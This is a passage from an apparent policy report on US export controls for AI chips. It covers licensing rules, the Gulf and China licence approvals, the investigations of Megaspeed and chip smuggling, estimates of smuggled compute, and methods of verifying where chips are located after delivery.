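The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that BIS kept its strict China-wide requirement when it made these changes. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the requirement now covered three of them, apart from a few close partners. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Group D:1 reflects national-security concerns and includes Vietnam and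 Armenia. Group D:4 reflects missile-technology concerns and has long included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the other Gulf monarchies, so the Gulf purchases came under the requirement in November 2023. BIS also began requiring licences for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever they wanted to put the chips.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The United States and 18 allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries almost none. Every other country would have had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

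Trusted buyers could have gone beyond these limits. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American* describes how a company based in the United States or an allied country could apply to be a "universal validated end user" and then build data centres almost anywhere without a new licence each time. The company would still have had to keep most of its compute in allied countries. Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, with a separate allowance of up to 320,000 H100e in a given country by the end of 2027.

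These plans would have produced some useful public data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to post each country's progress towards its allocation, and it advised in guidance that the party owning the compute should apply for trusted status. But chips for trusted buyers would not have counted towards a country's allocation. If G42 had obtained national status, the UAE's published total would have omitted G42's chips, and with them some of the largest clusters in the country.

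In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the agency confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test covers subsidiaries operating outside the embargoed countries. The guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require bona fide operators of existing data centres to stop work if they otherwise followed the rules.

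### The Gulf authorisations

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms. Outsiders therefore don't know how often the companies must report or whether they have to identify their tenants.

Microsoft has been more open about its purchases for the UAE. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there under licences from the Biden administration. In September it had received licences for GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of an H100's computing power, so these totals would be about a third as large if counted in H100s.

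| Buyer | Announced quantity | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 licences | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 |
| G42, November 2025 authorisation | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 88,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 authorisation | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 88,000 |

Microsoft's number is the largest in the announcements, but it represents only about a fifth as much compute as either of the others.

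G42's 35,000 chips would provide about a third of the roughly 100,000 needed for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The rest would require other licences, which might name G42 or an American partner such as Oracle. Humain's authorisation covers nearly twice the 18,000 GB300s in its first agreement with Nvidia, but only about 6% of its later target of up to 600,000 GPUs. Humain plans to put some of those in the United States, where it needs no export licence.

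Much less is public about deliveries. Some chips have reached both countries, but the Emirati announcement of May 2026 did not include a number, and Humain has not given one. The two authorisations are not enough to establish that 70,000 GB300s are installed in the Gulf.

### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, renting out chips was mostly outside the licensing system. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

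An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to American AI technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

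The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has several parts that matter for tracking chips. They apply to different places, and one applies from a different date.

| Requirement | Where it applies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to a data centre that will give "significant" compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Data centres in any foreign country | 19 November 2026 |
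| Licence to continue an existing service of this kind | The same | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Licence for advanced chips because of diversion risk | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 19 November 2026 |
| Restored licence requirement by destination | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf states through D:4 | 19 November 2026 |

The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

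"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or a little over 300 B200s. The threshold applies only to the compute that a data centre provides to restricted customers. The first phase of Stargate UAE, at 253,000 H100e, would pass it by giving such customers 0.3% of its capacity. Operators must also add together data centres that they have networked to work as one, so spreading a customer across linked sites would not avoid the rule.

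This greatly changes what the licensing system can record. A data centre may need a licence because it has signed a new customer, even though no hardware has moved. The owner or operator can be responsible even if it had no part in the original export. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts or products on social media and shopping sites. A company like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations, might therefore rent a large cluster for them without a licence but need one to train a frontier model on identical machines. It isn't obvious how an operator would verify which of the two a customer was doing.

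The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, so they can apply to a data centre in Japan or Abu Dhabi. Some early coverage got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

In the five countries with a diversion risk, an exporter needs no licence under that part of the rule if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter has to submit reports. This exclusion does not cover the Gulf, so Microsoft still needs a licence for a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

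### Whose headquarters counts

Licensing officers classify a buyer by where it wants the chips and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, which sometimes gives surprising results for state-linked buyers. In the table, the two sites in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi resemble existing projects, and the others are hypothetical.

| Buyer and site | Headquarters that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
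| Humain in Riyadh | Saudi Arabia | Yes, because of the destination |
| Humain in France | Saudi Arabia | Apparently not, unless it serves restricted customers above the threshold |
| Microsoft in Abu Dhabi | United States | Yes, because of the destination |
| Microsoft in Malaysia | United States | No, but the exporter must report |
| A Malaysian state fund's company in Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
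| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in Japan | China | Yes, because of its ultimate parent |

Humain is a fairly simple case, because its parent is Saudi whether the analyst stops at the Public Investment Fund or goes on to the state. But a wholly private company in Riyadh would get the same result, because the test establishes a buyer's nationality, not whether a government owns or directs it.

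The ultimate parent of a joint venture can be much harder to identify. The two groups of shareholders in the investment company MGX both lead back to Abu Dhabi, so their exact stakes don't affect where its ultimate parent is. A venture in Kuala Lumpur owned half by a Malaysian state fund and half by a Chinese cloud company would have no obvious ultimate parent. It would need a licence anyway because Malaysia is one of the five listed countries. If it built a data centre in Japan instead, whether it needed a licence could depend on which shareholder actually controlled it. The new rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries, so they would have to look beyond the venture's Malaysian address.

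Another BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least a 50% stake. It would cover the Kuala Lumpur venture if the venture's Chinese shareholder were on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027.

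The headquarters test can leave out state-linked compute at an American cloud company's site. Suppose Microsoft imports 5,000 chips into Malaysia and reserves them all for the Malaysian government. The reports would list an American recipient, and without further detail a reader could not recognise the chips as state-linked compute. If Microsoft rented them to a Chinese company instead, the data-centre control would apply, because the exclusion for American companies removes only the five-country requirement.

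### The licences for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some advanced chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Pillsbury (2026). Nvidia's H200 is well under the TPP limit, while AMD's MI325X is just under it at about 20,900.

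The conditions are unusually public because they are in the rule itself, published in the Federal Register. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to US customers. The Chinese recipient must screen remote users, and every shipment must be tested in the United States before export.

On 19 November 2026, the day the new data-centre rule took effect, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026),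 or about 26% of the number requested.

The tables are dated 11 May 2026 and list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They name the buyers, including little-known subsidiaries.

| Ultimate parent | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | 150,000 |
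| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through Oriental Power Holdings | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

These entries add up to 572,000, leaving about 308,000 chips for other approved buyers. The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, so it looks more like a ceiling per buyer and supplier than seven companies' actual needs. Subsidiaries also need to be grouped under their parents, because a reader who did not know that Oriental Power Holdings belongs to Tencent would count only half of Tencent's approved chips.

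If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would amount to about 880,000 H100e. The total would be somewhat higher if many were MI325Xs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so full delivery would have nearly doubled their capacity.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that shipments of H200s to China had begun but the number was "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. A licence does not oblige anyone to buy, and Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

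The 50% condition may also have made some of the approvals impossible to use in full. At least 300,000 of the approved chips are AMD's. If they are MI325Xs, AMD would first have to ship 600,000 of the same model to American customers. At roughly $20,000 each, those 600,000 chips would sell for $12 billion, more than 70% of the 2025 revenue of AMD's whole data-centre segment.

The records are also an incomplete list of approvals. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that a unit of the partly state-owned telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other companies were among the latest to receive permission. Those approvals may have come after the May tables, in which case the running total is higher than 879,868.

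The tables do not label buyers as state-linked. The committee and Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) both noted that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. A listing reflects an American judgement about military ties and does not show that the Chinese government owns the company or paid for its chips. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed using possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. A licence application alone cannot prove this, so it is a matter for investigators.

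### Objections and replies

Chipmakers have mostly objected to the breadth of the controls. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security. But when the rule came out, the association had warned that it would cause American companies to lose markets to foreign competitors, and Nvidia made much the same argument. The concern is reasonable in the long term, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what buyers choose now, because Epoch AI has found no evidence of large Huawei chip sales outside China.

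Importing governments disliked the Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries. The rule put 10 EU members in the favoured group and the other 17 in the middle one, and the European Commission replied that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Each country in the middle group was allocated 50,000 H100s, which its government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. That was probably more than most of these countries would need for university supercomputers, but it was less likely to be enough if Poland or Portugal hosted one of the EU's planned gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

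The new rule has prompted a similar complaint in South-East Asia. Singapore's government is reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A public research centre there now needs a licence to import advanced Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company nearby only has to file a report to import the same hardware. This gives American companies an advantage in the markets where governments want domestic alternatives to them.

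The US replies that these countries have a higher risk of diversion and that licensing only shipments to China is pointless if Chinese companies can rent the chips elsewhere. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the second point in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The argument about renting seems strong. The evidence for the choice of countries is uneven, with seizures and odd trade figures in Malaysia but much less on the public record about Brazil. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse status in its system, which gives their governments reason both to investigate and to resent the rule.

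Data-centre operators have a more specific legal complaint, because BIS had told the industry for years that cloud access was not an export. An operator that relied on this has a fair objection if the agency now treats its old contracts as violations. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". The 90-day period to apply for a licence helps with future service but may not settle liability for past rentals.

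Others think the administration is too lenient. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration has defended the China sales by saying the chips are generations behind the latest technology. That is true of each chip, but 880,000 of them would still have added substantially to China's supply. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress before such exports and let lawmakers block them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) also reports that the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and that Senate proposals would have Congress review China licences. With advance notice, lawmakers would learn about exports before the chips left instead of months later, but the public would still depend on a committee to publish the information.

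## Investigations of concealed buyers and diverted chips

The buyer an exporter names in a licence application may be acting for somebody else, or may send the chips on to another country. Investigators look for both. Their work reveals much more about individual buyers than trade statistics do, but most of what they have published concerns China, and courts have tested only a little of it.

### The investigators' sources

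Company registries list directors, shareholders and addresses, and sometimes the assets a company has pledged to lenders. They are good for showing that two companies are connected, but much less reliable for identifying who controls a company, because a registered shareholder may hold the shares for another person.

Public tenders are more direct evidence, because a university that publishes one normally names itself, the equipment it wants and, later, the winning supplier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Chinese tenders sometimes name restricted Nvidia chips, which are legal to sell inside China. Shipment records can link an importer to a particular product if they have not been falsified.

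Court filings often contain the best evidence because prosecutors can demand bank records and private messages. But an indictment is only the prosecution's account, and it may withhold the names of uncharged companies. Journalists add sales contracts, photographs of hardware and interviews with dealers, who have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they can supply.

### Chinese universities and the army

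In *Covert Compute* (September 2026), C4ADS used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate records to describe three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities and research institutes, shipments through third countries, and importers with opaque owners. The 50 shipments it traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia averaged about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

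The clearest evidence about state-linked buyers comes from Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, reports that a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100s. The supplier belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. In another example, Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

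In these cases the buyer is known, but the chips are hard to trace back to Nvidia. C4ADS found that universities often bought the chips as part of large orders for many products, from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia hardware.

C4ADS searched only about six months of government records and, as with the shipments, counted only chips that the documents named. It would have missed a contract for "one AI server" or an unpublished purchase, so 56 is a lower bound on restricted chips in Chinese public procurement. The figure is less clearly a lower bound on smuggling, because an A100 that an institute bought in 2025 might have entered China before the restrictions of October 2022, and Nvidia could legally sell the A800 there for another year.

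In a larger study of the Chinese military, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified a network of 374 companies, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial intermediaries. In some records, American chips were disguised inside server systems described as domestic. Costello's employer, the data company WireScreen, cautions that the study does not establish whether the deliveries took place or how the suppliers got the hardware.

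Some Chinese records conceal the buyer's name. According to The Wire China, this generally means the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. An analyst can then classify the purchase as public-sector without knowing who made it.

In 2024 C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. The records are strong evidence that Chinese public bodies kept seeking these chips after the controls began, but they give almost no indication of the total quantity.

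### Who owns Megaspeed?

Press reports cited by C4ADS describe Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. It is nominally a private company, but its owners and backers are hard to identify.

Megaspeed dates to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). At the time, it was a subsidiary of a Shenzhen games company, according to iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site citing the Associated Press. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, took ownership in March 2023, and the company's assets later grew 90-fold in about a year, to $3 billion.

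Tom's Hardware, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Chinese government financially backed 7Road's Singapore venture. It also reports that Megaspeed bought its servers from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese manufacturer Inspur.

Megaspeed's registered parent is now another Singapore company, Swiftdata. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reported that Swiftdata had moved its registration to the design firm's address in April. Reuters found that a 29-year-old had registered Megaspeed affiliates in several countries and given a newsagent's shop outside Melbourne as his address (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal*, 2026). These addresses are odd for a business with billions of dollars of hardware, but they don't identify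 an owner. C4ADS concludes only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Registry records also connect Megaspeed to Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex can claim the equipment if the subsidiary breaks certain obligations. The agreement dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's stock, alleges that Alibaba may have passed billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The pledge confirms some financial relationship, but not the amount.

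Backing from the Chinese government could make Megaspeed a state-linked buyer, depending on the size and terms of the investment. Money from Alibaba would make its purchases Chinese-financed but still private. Some US officials suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence, but such ties would not by themselves mean that the Chinese state owned the company or paid for its chips.

The location of some chips is also unclear. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Senator Cotton's office published a letter in October 2025 describing press reports that US officials had found chips still boxed at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips could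 have been awaiting installation there or shipment elsewhere.

### The inquiries in Singapore and the United States

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

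Singapore's inquiry began in February 2025 and concerns possible false declarations about server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Police could not determine this from Singapore's own records, so they asked the United States and other countries for information, particularly about the American server maker Supermicro. The ministry says they have received little.

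In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have relied on fraud law in server cases. They had charged four people and four companies by July 2026 and charged more in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). A conviction would prove that a buyer had deceived a supplier, but not necessarily where the servers went.

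On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion.

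Both countries were still investigating Megaspeed on 24 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The table shows where the main allegations stood in early December 2026.

| Allegation | Source | Response or status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US officials cited in press reports | Megaspeed and Nvidia deny it; US criminal investigation open |
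| The Chinese government backed the company | The New York Times | No public proof |
| Alibaba paid for the chips | Culper Research | Pledge to Apex confirmed, payments unproven |
| Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence | US officials cited in press reports | Beijing denies it; Singapore did not investigate her for espionage |

Megaspeed bases its denial on inspections. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that US officials, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had visited its sites and found no violations. Nvidia says the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But the Justice Department continued its criminal investigation after the US inspection, so it evidently did not consider the matter closed. Megaspeed has since hired an American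 law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the company published a full count by serial number, that would be much better evidence than anything now public.

Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators in the Megaspeed case and whether anybody halted the Commerce Department's work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

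### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Investigators have documented only some of the chip smuggling into China. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that the total compute smuggled through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips, with a median estimate of 660,000.

Epoch AI estimates the same flow twice. It starts with chips leaving legal channels, using a list of 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It then applies a calculation of roughly this form:

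smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed makes up about 111,000 H100e. The other 141,000 come from a US indictment of Supermicro employees, whom prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of those servers reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did.

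At the midpoints of those assumptions, the 12 cases total about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI applies a general discount of about 20% for inaccurate reports, which lowers this to roughly 153,000. Its central guess is that only a quarter of smuggling becomes known, which would put the true flow at about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI based its guess at the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. The result also depends on how many of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case went to China. It is about 430,000 H100e if none did and about 790,000 if all did.

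The second estimate starts from the resale market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through such sellers

Journalists have found dozens of dealers. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year and together handled 82% of the trade, the total would be about 146,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000. A typical dealer's sales are very uncertain and could plausibly range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

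| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the diversion and resale estimates, with more weight on the diversion cases because they include specific quantities. Adding the estimates would count chips twice, since a smuggled chip has to leave a legal channel and then reach a user. If a Chinese company sets up its own front company to buy chips, Epoch AI counts the final handover as a resale.

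Averaging the two estimates gives a low end of 290,000, which is higher than the low end of either. That is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent. The evidence behind them overlaps somewhat, since five of the smaller cases appear in both sets, and the dealers the Financial Times described in 2025 may have been selling some of the Supermicro servers. The true range is therefore probably wider than the published one. Similar estimates by the think tank CNAS and by ChinaTalk do little to narrow it, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure.

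The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### The effect on national totals

Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled compute is roughly a third of China's total compute. China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled share could be from about 20% to 57%. The median estimate would raise Chinese companies' share of the world total, which is about 20 million H100e, from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%.

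The world total should stay the same, because chipmakers had already counted the smuggled chips when they sold them. This compute must be subtracted from another owner's or country's figure. In the ownership data, most of it would come from "Other", which would shrink from about 3.4 million H100e to 2.7 million.

The table shows what can go wrong, on the assumption that all of Megaspeed's missing chips went from Malaysia to China.

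| Method | Malaysia (H100e) | China (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian imports only | 111,000 | 0 | 111,000 |
| Malaysian imports plus a smuggling estimate | 111,000 | 111,000 | 222,000 |
| Imports corrected for diversion | 0 | 111,000 | 111,000 |

Using only import records places diverted chips in the wrong country, and adding a smuggling estimate without correcting the import figures counts them twice. The trade gap with Malaysia suggests that China's own import records may already include some smuggled servers, so adding Epoch AI's estimate to a customs-based figure for China could also count chips twice.

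A hidden state link causes a different error, because the owner is misclassified even if the chips' location is known. If the Chinese state turned out to control Megaspeed, up to 136,000 GPUs would be reclassified from private to state-linked, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the Jean Zay extension contain together. A list of public supercomputers would have missed all of Megaspeed's GPUs.

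### Openly state-linked buyers

Chinese universities and military units appear in this evidence as recipients of restricted chips. Diversion from a government programme would instead involve, for example, a national AI company reselling part of its licensed allocation. Epoch AI's list of 12 cases does not name any openly state-linked buyer as the source of diverted chips, and no such diversion is publicly documented for G42 or Humain. One possible exception is the front company in the Supermicro indictment, which prosecutors identify only as "Company-1". According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, which would be unusual for a national data-centre programme.

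The lack of cases is only weak evidence that state-linked buyers keep their chips. Epoch AI's list ends in 2025, and the US government authorised the first big purchases by G42 and Humain only in November of that year. A government would also be harder to investigate than a private company. Singapore's police could interview Megaspeed's chief executive and impound her passport, but in a state-run programme, the police and customs officers who would normally provide evidence work for the same government as the buyer.

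Public tenders and registries would not help much either. A sovereign fund can buy through a subsidiary that publishes no tenders, and a registry can correctly list the fund as the owner without showing whether the chips are still in the building.

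## Checking the location of chips after delivery

An inspector can check whether a buyer's chips are still in its data centre by counting them there. Alternatively, the owner can report their location, or a remote test can estimate it from how quickly the chips respond to a signal. By December 2026, both Nvidia and leading members of Congress wanted to make such checks compulsory for many foreign buyers.

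### Inspections and owner reports

BIS sends officials abroad for end-use checks, visits to confirm that a buyer has the goods and uses them as declared. A thorough inspector matches each chip's serial number against the exporter's list, because counting servers would not reveal whether chips had been removed from them. BIS cannot do this often. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

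Nvidia also visits customers' sites after shipment, though in the Megaspeed case its visits left about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

An inspection covers only the day of the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an operator with warning can move incriminating objects. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound. A company that had sold some of its chips could also borrow servers from another site for the day. Serial numbers would expose this only if the inspectors at both sites compared their lists.

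Owner reports are cheaper. An owner can send a list from its inventory software, show the racks by video, or mail selected chips to an inspector. But a dishonest owner can sell the chips and then send an old list.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These devices can help catch smugglers while a shipment is in transit, but they stop being useful once someone unpacks the servers.

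### Timing a chip's reply

Remote location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time this takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

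A 4-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 400 km of the landmark. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight and equipment takes time to respond. Someone cheating with a radio link could raise this limit to about 600 km, because radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer, so a 4-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not there. But a 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it has left.

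A reply within 4 milliseconds places a chip within 400 km of a landmark, which is too imprecise in the Gulf. A circle with that radius around Abu Dhabi includes Qatar's capital and part of the Iranian coast. A reply within 1 millisecond would reduce the radius to 100 km and exclude both. Extra landmarks also help, because the chip has to be in the area where all their circles overlap.

GPS is much more precise than timing, but its signals are weak inside buildings and easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favoured timing for these reasons and considered it precise enough for export controls.

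The secret key is a weak point because someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract it, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A small device near the landmark could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in another country. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. That is promising, but a national fleet might have tens of thousands of nearly identical chips.

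### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, timing (which CSET calls ping-based verification), and inference from the networks a chip connects to. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

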